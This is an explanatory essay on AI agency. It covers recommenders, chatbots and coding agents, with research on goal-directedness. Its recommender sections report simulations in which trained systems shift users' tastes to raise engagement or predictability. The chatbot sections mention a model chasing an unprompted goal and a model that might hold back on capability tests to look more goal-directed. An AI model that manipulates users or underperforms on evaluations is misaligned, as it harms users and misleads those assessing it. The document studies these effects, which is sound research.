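Any feed influences people. Even a feed that shows the newest posts first can make someone angry, but it would show the same posts in the same order if they calmed that person instead. Kenton and colleagues call such influence incidental. On their causal definition, influence is goal-directed only if a change in how the system's actions affect people would change the system's behavior.

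They apply this test to a proposal for making recommenders safer. Several researchers had worried that recommenders might push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict and so easier to supply with things they will click on. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggested in 2021 that developers reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than the user's actual clicks. Because the model would represent the user's opinions before any recommendation, changing the real person's mind would seem not to increase the recommender's reward.

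Kenton and colleagues found that whether a recommender adapts to its effects on people depends on how someone built the model that predicts their clicks. Developers commonly train such models on records of what earlier users saw and clicked. Suppose people who watch one angry political video tend to become angrier and click more. The records include those clicks, so the model predicts many clicks for anyone shown such a video, and the recommender learns to show them. If the same videos put people off politics, the records would be different, and so would the predictions and the recommendations. The recommender is therefore adapting to how its choices change people, even though it is never rewarded for a real click.

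A model that left out the effect of content on opinions would break this link. Kenton and colleagues think that Everitt and colleagues probably had such a model in mind. But the original diagram of the system looks the same whether or not the model includes this effect, so an auditor who saw only the diagram could declare a manipulative recommender safe.

The recommender adapts when it is retrained on new records. If the developers froze it, it would keep showing angry videos even after people's reactions changed. As with the thermostat, the system that passes the causal test includes the process that produces the policy.

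### Simulated users

A recommender whose developers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system will start changing its users in this way. They say that an incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the system would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. Even if the incentive is not hidden, a system may fail to pursue it, for example because the task is too difficult.

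One of their tests has no users. At each step, a program predicts two random numbers, both of which average zero, and its error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error at that step. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will have no variance at the next step and will be easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected error, but it lowers the total if it removes more variance than that. A program that minimizes only its current error should never learn to do this.

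Ordinary learning programs almost never learned to make their own future tasks easier. The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Each learner was still trained only on its current error, but those that happened to make their future tasks easier did better and so were copied. Large populations often developed this behavior. The measure of success had stayed the same, so a company could make a routine improvement to its training method and unintentionally get a recommender that acts on its users.

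Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more drift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly competent systems exploit their effect on users.

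The researchers built this simulation so that recommendations would change the simulated people, and they found that the training method affected how much those people changed. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that improved its surroundings would leave the benefit to another. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

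*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a short-sighted recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users towards those tastes.

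Engagement alone would not reveal a problem, since a recommender that completely overwrote someone's tastes would score well as long as the person stayed engaged. Carroll and colleagues therefore also valued the items people chose by the tastes they had started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
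|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning that also counts the other two values | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, by concentrating users' tastes in one region. Their eventual choices had almost no value by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction but less far, so a system can shift tastes without planning to. Rewarding the long-run recommender for all three values reduced engagement somewhat and prevented most of the shift.

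This shows that long-run training can produce such behaviour, but not how common it is. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change people, and that real users are more complicated. Their remedy also has a drawback, because people sometimes change their tastes for good reasons. Krueger and colleagues prefer a recommender with no incentive to change people's preferences to one with an incentive to preserve them, because the second might keep someone from hearing a good argument.

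### Real users

In 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. Switching also moved an index of all their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

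Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither change affected which party people supported. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. They caution that people who had chosen different feeds may also differ in ways the study did not measure.

This is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the algorithm selected posts because of their effect on anyone's politics. The posts it selected had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 for those in the chronological feed. A system that selected posts only for their popularity could have had the same political effect as a side effect.

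An experiment with a browser extension shows even more clearly that influence doesn't require adaptation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), the researchers chose which posts to move up or down in people's feeds on X, using a rule that had no goal concerning how anyone felt. Showing people less partisan hostility lowered their anger by about 5 points while they were using the feed, and showing them more raised it by about 5. Neither effect was detectable after the experiment.

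Luo and colleagues found evidence of a recommender that did adapt. In spring 2022, the Chinese video app ran a campaign to get people to go to bed, using short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app added a fixed bonus to these videos' scores for a random 10% of users, until the user had received one. Among 100,000 of these users, 18.5% received a reminder during the campaign, compared with 2.3% of 100,000 other users.

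The group with the bonus spent 14.75% more time on the app at night, and 2.18% more overall. In the eighth week after the campaign, their night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and that the reminders supplied the missing evidence. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of these users' recommendations than of other people's, and books a 2.4% smaller share. In general, a category gained more if celebrity fans had already been seeing a lot of it. People also became more likely to play what the app recommended. If the videos had merely advertised celebrities, one would expect this increase to follow the same pattern, but it did not. Viewing of live streams, which this recommender does not select, stayed the same.

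Some of the change may not be due to learning. Scores depend on the time of day, so people who stay up later could get a different mix of videos from a recommender that has not changed. But even if Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender adapted to tastes that people already had. Their experiment does not show that it changed those tastes, let alone that it chose videos to change them.

So none of these field experiments detects the effect seen in the simulations. To look for it, a platform could randomly assign people to a recommender trained on immediate responses or one trained on months of engagement, and track their interests under each. A difference would suggest that the longer horizon matters, though researchers would still need to rule out that the long-run system had simply learned people's existing tastes better. Chan and colleagues considered measuring such effects in real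 recommenders an open problem.

### Who answers for a recommender

The worry that computers obscure responsibility is older than these systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, by Cooper, Moss and colleagues, revisits Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 warning that society was eroding accountability by delegating important functions to computers. Critics also say that talk of AI agency hides the people behind a product, making the product seem to have come about by itself and obscuring the often exploited workers whose labour it depends on. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent AI is a tool* reports a similar complaint about human-machine "collaboration", which critics say requires partners with comparable capacities for intentional action or moral responsibility.

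Chan and colleagues reply that calling a system an agent does not transfer any responsibility to it. Their comparison with employers refers to negligent hiring, where the employer is at fault for choosing someone unsuitable. A company that lets a recommender run millions of feeds without checking its effects could be at fault in much the same way. They would also hold regulators to account and examine the commercial pressures on developers. They cite a survey about fictional robots in which most people placed moral responsibility on the developers rather than the machines. This is mild reassurance that the public does not take such language to excuse developers.

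The word "agent" could still mislead people, but so could the view that an algorithm is only instructions. If companies answered only for the instructions they wrote, the company behind the video app could point out that no line of its code told anyone to stay awake, and that its one deliberate change was a reminder to sleep. Describing the recommender as an agent makes that excuse harder to accept, because the company gave the system a goal and left the method open, and so had reason to check which methods it found. A regulator who took this view would ask what the recommender maximises, over what period, and which records its developers used to build their model of the user.

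## A chatbot without tools: the disputed middle case

Unlike a recommendation algorithm, which chooses among things that other people made, a chatbot composes its own output. Without tools, it can only produce text, and after each reply nothing more happens until the person writes again. Many chatbots can now search the web or run code, but every agent that developers build around a language model still contains a system that only turns text into more text. Researchers disagree about whether that system is already an agent.

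### How a chatbot produces a reply

Developers typically train a chatbot in two stages. In the first, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible token a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the token that actually comes next more likely.

The second stage trains this predictor to answer questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The chatbot then gets a higher reward for answers that this model rates highly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, this way. Developers can do without human raters when a program can check the answer, as with many maths problems.

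The model writes a reply one token at a time. After it picks a token, the software adds that token to the text, and the model processes the longer text to pick the next one. If the user responds, the software sends the whole conversation through the model again, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next.

### What a chatbot acts on

One can draw the boundary of a chatbot's environment in at least three places:

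| Environment | Action | What comes back | Possible goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text so far | Adding a token | The longer text | A reply that earns a high reward |
| The conversation | Sending a reply | The user's next message | A satisfied user |
| The world beyond the reader | Giving advice that someone follows | Only what the user reports | Whatever the user wants to achieve |

A chatbot without tools can affect the world only if a reader acts on what it writes, which is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 a low score for efficacy. Franklin and Graesser are stricter because they require an agent to act for itself. By their definition, a chatbot that writes a recipe has not acted on the kitchen, even if a reader cooks the meal.

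*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) defines agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. A reader is an agent, so a chatbot that falsely reassures someone about chest pain has affected an agent before that person decides whether to call an ambulance. Similarly, a doctor who phones instructions to a nurse has acted, even though the nurse gives the injection.

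The size of a chatbot's influence doesn't determine whether it is an agent. *Agency from a causal perspective* observes that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it interacts only with its developers or with millions of users. But a printed encyclopedia also influences millions of readers, and nobody thinks it acts. If a chatbot does act, it is presumably because something in it selects words for their effects.

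### A function from text to text

The simplest argument against calling a chatbot an agent is that it only maps input to output. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of university course slides, describes a language model on its own as such a function, with no memory between calls and no ability to form plans, track goals over time or interact with an environment.

Being a function cannot be what disqualifies a chatbot, because every policy maps observations to actions, including the policy of a mouse or a driverless car. The lack of memory matters less than it seems to, because the model receives a record of the conversation each time it replies. Someone with amnesia can similarly pursue a project by rereading a diary every morning. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning before it answers can also make a plan within a single reply.

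A better argument is that a chatbot has no norms of its own. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) places language models between inflated and dismissive accounts, and treats them as a kind of language automaton rather than as agents. This fits the conditions for agency that Barandiaran had earlier set out with Di Paolo and Rohde, because people decide what counts as a good reply, and a bad one does not affect the processes that keep the chatbot running. Jaeger's objection that algorithms have no goals of their own also applies here, and Bent's minimum requirements exclude basic chatbots for a more practical reason, that they do too little. Someone who accepts that a thermostat's built-in target is enough for agency will not be persuaded by the argument from norms here either.

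### The actor and the character

Another account attributes the agency to the characters that a model plays. In 2022, an online writer known as janus described language models as simulators, and in 2023 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues described them in a similar way, as playing roles. A model that has learned to continue all kinds of text can continue a detective story in which the detective wants to catch a murderer. The detective has a goal within the story, but it doesn't follow that the model wants anyone caught. On this account, the helpful assistant in a chat window is another character. Developers create it by having the model continue a conversation in which an assistant is helpful.

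Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may write that it has thought of one when nothing in the model corresponds to that choice. If the user has it generate its last answer again, it may name a different object that also fits everything it wrote before. The character has something in mind, while the model has only a range of ways to continue the text. (A chatbot that first writes private notes could commit itself to an object there.)

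This explains why a chatbot can seem to want one thing in one conversation and the opposite in the next, but it is a less convincing reason to dismiss the character's agency. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarises an argument by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who propose that something has no mental states of its own if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This rules out mental states in a marionette, whose behaviour is explained by the puppeteer's beliefs and desires, and in a fictional character, whose behaviour is explained by the author's. But if the model behind the assistant has no beliefs or desires, as a strict version of the simulator account holds, then the assistant has no author in this sense, and the comparison with fiction doesn't show that its agency is only pretend.

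Training on feedback also weakens the comparison with an actor. An actor who plays the same part in every performance, with a director correcting any slips, acquires stable dispositions that an audience can rely on. Whether the goal belongs to the actor or to the part may then matter little to someone who only wants to predict what the chatbot will write.

### Why reward might make the difference

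The philosopher Patrick Butlin offers a reason to think that the second stage of training, but not the first, matters for agency. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to produce an output in response to some feature of its environment, through an internal state that indicates that feature (*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, 2022). A bird that learns to peck at red pellets qualifies. So does AlexNet, a well-known program for labeling photographs, which learns to output "panda" through internal patterns that occur with pictures of pandas. This is a problem for the theory, because AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

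Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. The system must learn to produce outputs because they help it do well over a whole episode, for example by making later rewards available. AlexNet cannot learn this, because its label for one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next.

Prediction training has the same structure. If a model predicts "dog" where the text has "cat", the next word of the text does not change, so the model cannot learn to choose a word for its effect on later words. The model's own words become part of its input only after this training, when people use it. Butlin concluded that models with only this training are not agents.

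Reward training changes the structure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replies receive an average reward of 0.8 when they begin by listing what the question leaves unclear, and 0.5 when they begin with a guess. Training will make the lists more common because of what tends to follow them, even if the lists themselves are worth nothing. This resembles Monte Carlo control, a simple method that favours actions that are followed by a high total reward on average. Butlin considers that method sufficient for agency.

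How far this goes depends on where the episode ends. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin later accepted, with qualifications, that chatbots trained with human feedback are agents, because the training makes individual tokens sensitive to instrumental value but deals with one prompt at a time, not whole conversations. Butlin's earlier paper suggests why this limit matters. It generally denies agency to systems that choose repeatedly among slot machines, since no choice changes the situation in which they make the next one. A chatbot rewarded after each reply is in much the same position over the course of a conversation. It could be an agent when composing a paragraph but not when steering a discussion, and rewarding whole conversations would remove that limit.

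The later paper, *The Agency in Language Agents*, also treats a chatbot without such fine-tuning as borderline. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the doubt arises because these systems select their outputs by querying language models. The verdict depends on whether a model learns from its prompt systematically enough to count as learning what serves a goal.

On this view, two chatbots that give identical replies can differ in agency. Suppose a company trains one chatbot by reward and then trains a second purely to imitate the first one's replies. Butlin accepts that a perfect imitator is not an agent, because only the original's learning was sensitive to instrumental value. Kenton and colleagues' causal test would generally exclude both chatbots once their developers had frozen them, whereas Butlin still counts a frozen system as an agent if the right kind of learning explains its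 outputs. A user would notice no difference between the two chatbots, so Butlin's criterion is better suited to explaining where a system's behaviour comes from than to predicting it.

*Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* warns that researchers who use "agent" for anything reinforcement learning produces are assuming that it is one, and recommends the neutral word "policy". Butlin argues that such systems can be agents instead of assuming it, but we still shouldn't assume what their goals are. Rewards change a network's parameters, and a chatbot that has earned high ratings need not have high ratings as its goal.

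### A low degree of agency

If agency comes in degrees, a chatbot can have some without having much. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* rates systems on three abilities that together make up what it calls functional agency:

| System | Generating actions | Modelling outcomes | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | From the current reading only | None | None |
| Language model | From the conversation so far | By association: which responses go with which prompts | To the context, without changing its parameters |
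| Driverless car | From an estimate of its own state and its surroundings | By intervention: what steering and braking will do | To road conditions |
| Robotic gripper | From an estimate of where the object is | By intervention: how force moves the object | By updating its policy after successes and failures |
| Human | From flexible knowledge and beliefs | By counterfactuals: what would have happened otherwise | By reflecting on how to learn |

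The language model has some functional agency, but ranks below humans on all three abilities and below the car on the second.

That second rating is important because *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that an agent's essential property is the ability to make counterfactual models of what its actions would lead to. On this definition, a system that represents only associations would not be an agent. But the rating is probably too low for current chatbots. It fits a model trained only on existing text, whereas a model with reward training has also produced its own outputs and received feedback on the results.

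Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think large models arguably show the highest level of agency of any AI so far, because they interact with users, work without step-by-step guidance, adapt to feedback and pursue objectives. The conclusions differ largely because Wissuchek and Zschech count a system as pursuing objectives even when users set its goals, and because one of their examples is a model that breaks down managing a meeting into scheduling participants, transcribing and following up. A chatbot without tools could draft the agenda but could not schedule the participants.

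### Scoring a chatbot against a goal

These positions would be easier to assess if researchers could measure how strongly a model pursues a goal. The score that MacDermott and colleagues proposed, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares two predictions of a system's choices. For a single choice it is:

score = max over p of E[log p(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Here s is the situation, d is the option the system chooses, n is the number of options, and E is an average over what the system actually does. The prediction p comes from a family of imaginary systems that pursue the goal with varying competence and are otherwise as random as possible:

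p(d | s) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d in s)

A β of zero means choosing at random, and a very high β means almost always choosing the best option. If the system makes several choices, their contributions add up.

Suppose a traveller pastes in a timetable and asks a chatbot to pick one of two trains, only one of which arrives by noon. The chatbot names the right train 95% of the time, and the traveller takes whichever it names. The best prediction has an average log probability of 0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05, or −0.20. Guessing at even odds gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.49, out of a possible 0.69.

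If the traveller follows the advice only half the time and otherwise tosses a coin, the score is still 0.49, because a higher β offsets the weaker effect of the advice. The score therefore reflects how reliably the chatbot's choices favour the goal, not how much they affect the result.

MacDermott and colleagues ran their tests in simple grid worlds, not on language models. They warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would tell us little, because any system that always does the same thing looks perfectly goal-directed towards doing that. The test needs a target beyond the text, such as the arrival time, and a way to try different behaviour in the same environment. For a system that takes instructions, the target must also include the instruction. Otherwise a chatbot that gives early trains to people who want them and late trains to everyone else would seem to have no aim.

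Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted something easier to compute. They compare two ways of creating a system. One picks its behaviour at random, and the other picks a reward function at random and then finds behaviour that earns nearly the maximum. The score is the ratio between how likely the observed behaviour is under each:

G = P(behaviour | reward) / P(behaviour | random)

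A classifier can estimate this ratio. If both kinds of system are equally common and the classifier gives an 80% probability that a system came from a reward function, G is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In 10,000 small artificial environments, the most useful clue was whether a system chose to stay where it was. Systems that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and kept more options within reach.

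For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced the comparison with a looser one between sparse and dense training. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on maths problems. Some versions got feedback on every token and others on one random token per text. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. It still separated the two kinds when the models were fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems, and it placed models that got feedback on ten tokens between them.

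The comparison assumes that a system with few rewards has to look further ahead. That makes sense in a maze where only one square gives a reward, but a model that gets feedback on one token is still only learning to predict that token. The classifier detected an effect of the models' training, which need not be a goal. By Butlin's criterion, this fine-tuning would not have made any of the models an agent.

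### Ability and effort

A bad answer may mean that a chatbot cannot do better or that it did not use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

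Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, and the model is able to build one of 18 cm. If it builds one of 17 cm, its score is 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

The blocks existed only in text. Each was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a model could measure one by writing a command, which returned a height with a typical error of 10%. To find out what a model was capable of, Everitt and colleagues first had it estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated which towers it would build if it made errors of the same size in the full task. There were four tasks:

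- Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest tower from two of them.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible and state the answer.
- Plan and execute: build those two towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

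They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs for each setting. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

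The length of the text did not fully explain this. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when the models had to manage the whole task. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower but no better than other models when it also had to plan, so its greater skill did not come with greater goal-directedness. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

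That stability is hard to explain with a simple version of the role-play account, which holds that effort depends mostly on the part the model is playing. Everitt and colleagues tried changing the part by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its results and discouragement worsened them, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

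All eight models are now old, so the experiment is more useful as a method than as a description of current chatbots. Most of its tasks also gave the models an environment that responded to their commands, which a plain chatbot lacks. The exception was the cognitive effort task, which a model could complete in one reply, and several models used their abilities fully on it. The shortfall appeared mainly when a model had to keep gathering information over many steps.

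### Beliefs inside the model

A model that goes the wrong way may be pursuing its goal with a mistaken picture of the world. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which had to reach a goal square in mazes presented as text. It chose a best move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

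The researchers then trained small classifiers to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The reconstructed maps usually put the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but often missed the walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since there are only four moves and often more than one is best, but the result suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

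Another classifier correctly predicted the model's next move from its activations 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This makes it harder to claim that a language model has nothing like a plan, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses the map or the plan to choose its moves. When the researchers altered the activations, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once.

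### Goals that nobody put in the prompt

All of these experiments with mazes and blocks gave the model a goal in its instructions. They can show whether it understands the goal, how well its actions serve the goal and whether it uses its full abilities, which is useful to know about a chatbot that people will give tasks to. They can't show what, if anything, the model would pursue without those instructions.

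Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A low score could therefore mean that a model has weak goals or has another goal the test did not include. The method also assumes that a model tries hard on the small tasks that measure its abilities, so a model that held back equally on small and large tasks could look fully goal-directed.

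There is slight evidence in the maze study that GPT-OSS-20B pursued an aim nobody had given it. When it needed a key to open a door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

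One could call this a goal of the model's own, a habit, or a character doing what characters in games do. As Rajcic and Søgaard argued about the mouse and its cheese, the same behaviour fits several goals, which can be told apart only in new situations. Researchers could state in the prompt that touching the key loses the game. If the model found ways around that rule to get the key, a goal would be the better explanation. If it were a habit, the behaviour should either continue despite the rule or disappear.

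Even a stable goal might not amount to a desire. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* recounts Butlin's use of Radioman, a character invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman turns on every radio he finds but sees no value in doing so, and the urge is unconnected to anything else he cares about. Butlin holds that a desire must also play a role in practical reasoning and belong to a set of desires that experience tends to make coherent. Whether a chatbot meets the first condition depends on whether its training has given it the function of producing outputs that serve a stated goal. The block and maze experiments offer some evidence that it has, but none about the second condition, because the researchers supplied each goal and withdrew it when the run ended.

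## A coding agent: a language model given tools and a loop

A chatbot without tools can suggest how to correct a faulty program, but someone else has to make the change, run the program and report the result. A coding agent does these things itself, often with the same language model inside. The difference is the scaffold, which runs the commands the model writes and adds the results to the model's next input. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

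### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a payroll program gets night workers' pay wrong. It calculates the length of a shift by subtracting the start time from the end time, so a shift from 22:00 to 6:00 lasts 6 − 22 = −16 hours. An employee who knows only that the pay is wrong asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent can search the company's code, read and edit files, and run tests, which are short programs that check whether the code gives the right answer in particular cases. An invented but realistic run might go like this:

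1. The model writes a command to search the code for the word "shift". The scaffold runs the search and returns the names of three files.
2. The model requests the file that calculates hours. The scaffold returns its text, which includes the faulty subtraction.
3. The model writes a new test, which expects 8 hours for a shift from 22:00 to 6:00, and runs it. The test fails with a result of −16.
4. The model edits the calculation to keep only the remainder after dividing by 24, which turns −16 into 8.
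5. The model runs all the tests. The new one passes, but an old one now fails, because a shift from 0:00 to 24:00 counts as 0 hours instead of 24.
6. The model edits the line again, so that it adds 24 only if the shift ends at an earlier hour than it started.
7. The model runs all the tests again, and they pass.
8. The model writes a summary for the employee. The summary contains no command, so the scaffold ends the loop.

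As in a chat, the model receives the whole record again at each step. Here the record includes the model's earlier commands and their results. This record is the history that a policy maps to an action.

A chatbot might well have suggested the change in step 4 and stopped there. An employee who copied that change into the program would have fixed the night shifts but broken the 24-hour ones, perhaps without noticing. The agent detected the error because the result of its first attempt became part of the input for its second. Unlike the payroll program it is repairing, the agent therefore meets Franklin and Graesser's condition that a system's actions affect what it senses later.

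More steps also give the agent more chances to make a mistake. If every step had a 99% chance of being right and the agent never recovered from a mistake, it would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Test results let the agent catch some of its mistakes. Anthropic warns that errors can compound and that agents cost more to run. It notes that developers often set a maximum number of steps. An agent can also pause to ask a person for information or a decision.

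How well a coding agent works depends a lot on its tools. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent for SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, they spent more time improving its tools than its overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with file paths relative to the current folder. After the engineers changed the tool to require full paths, the same model stopped making these mistakes.

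### The same fix as a workflow

Anthropic calls all such combinations of language models and tools "agentic systems", but in 2024 it divided them into workflows, where a programmer codes the steps in advance, and agents, where the model decides which steps to take and which tools to use.

A workflow for the payroll bug could send the model the employee's complaint and a list of files, and prompt it to choose one to open. The workflow would then load that file, prompt the model for a corrected version and run the tests. If they all passed, it would submit the change. Otherwise, it would pass the case to an engineer. If the model made the same first correction as before, the old test would fail and an engineer would have to finish the job.

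The programmer could add a rule that sends any failed test back to the model and allows three more attempts. The workflow would then probably fix the bug too, so a loop alone does not make a system an agent in Anthropic's sense. But the workflow would still get stuck on problems its programmer had not foreseen. If the tests would not start because a piece of software was missing, an agent could install it, while the workflow would use up its three attempts rewriting a calculation that might already be correct.

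Both versions run on algorithms and contain the same model. They differ in how much of the order of steps the programmer left to the model, which is a matter of degree. For example, in one of Anthropic's workflows, a central model breaks a task into parts, hands them to other models and combines their results. The programmer fixed this sequence, but the central model decides what the parts are and how many to create. Anthropic recommends this workflow for coding products that change many files at once, which is also a typical job for an agent.

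A more agentic system is not necessarily better. Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest design that works, and considers workflows more predictable for well-defined tasks. A company that gets the same kind of payroll complaint every week might reasonably prefer a workflow.

### OpenAI's four components

In 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, proposed treating agency in AI as a matter of degree from the start. By a system's agenticness they mean how far it can achieve complex goals in complicated settings, adapting as it goes and needing little supervision. It has four components:

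- Goal complexity is how hard the system's goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve.
- Environmental complexity is how complex the settings are in which it can succeed, for example how many tools and people they involve and how long the task takes.
- Adaptability is how well it copes with new or unexpected circumstances.
- Independent execution is how far it can reliably achieve its goals without human intervention or supervision.

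The white paper gives no numerical scale, so the ratings below are only illustrative. They compare three ways of using one language model on the payroll bug.

| Component | Chatbot without tools | Workflow without retries | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | Medium: suggests corrections, and answers many other questions | Low: handles one kind of repair | Medium: delivers a working repair, and can do many other programming tasks |
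| Environmental complexity | Low: only the text that the employee pastes in | Low: one file and a set of tests | Medium: the whole codebase and several tools |
| Adaptability | Low, unless the employee reports what went wrong | Low: stops when a test fails | High: revises its first correction |
| Independent execution | Low: the employee does the rest | High for expected cases, low for others | High, if the employee lets it run |

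The coding agent does at least as well as the others on every component, but the order of the chatbot and the workflow depends on which component matters more. The table also shows no natural line between agents and everything else. Shavit and colleagues likewise considered GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, very different from the AI agents of science fiction, but saw no clear line between the two.

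The white paper includes Deep Blue among earlier generations of agentic systems, which did not explicitly reason through language. Deep Blue would rate high for the difficulty of its goal, beating Kasparov, and for its independence, since nobody had to choose its moves during the game. It would rate lower on environmental complexity, because in the paper's example a program that plays only chess has less of it than one that plays every board game.

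Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is conceptually distinct from generality, but they rate a system as more agentic if it can pursue a wider range of goals or succeed in a wider range of environments. A coding agent that learned to book flights would become more agentic by this measure even if it fixed bugs exactly as before. People who want to know how independently it fixes bugs should therefore look at the other two components separately.

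### Design and control

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, decided against adding another definition. They instead collected the factors that lead people to call a system based on a language model more agentic, and found three clusters:

- The environment and goals are more complex, and nobody tells the system how to reach the goals.
- The system takes instructions in ordinary language and acts for the user with less supervision.
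- The system's design includes tools or planning, or lets the language model decide what happens next.

The first two clusters largely match OpenAI's components. The third instead describes the system's design, and a more elaborate design need not achieve more. Kapoor and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They compared much simpler methods with published agents that debug their code, reflect on their errors or explore alternative solutions. One simple method called the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests, and made its output slightly more random each time. It was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more to run than this method, and a third cost over 50 times more.

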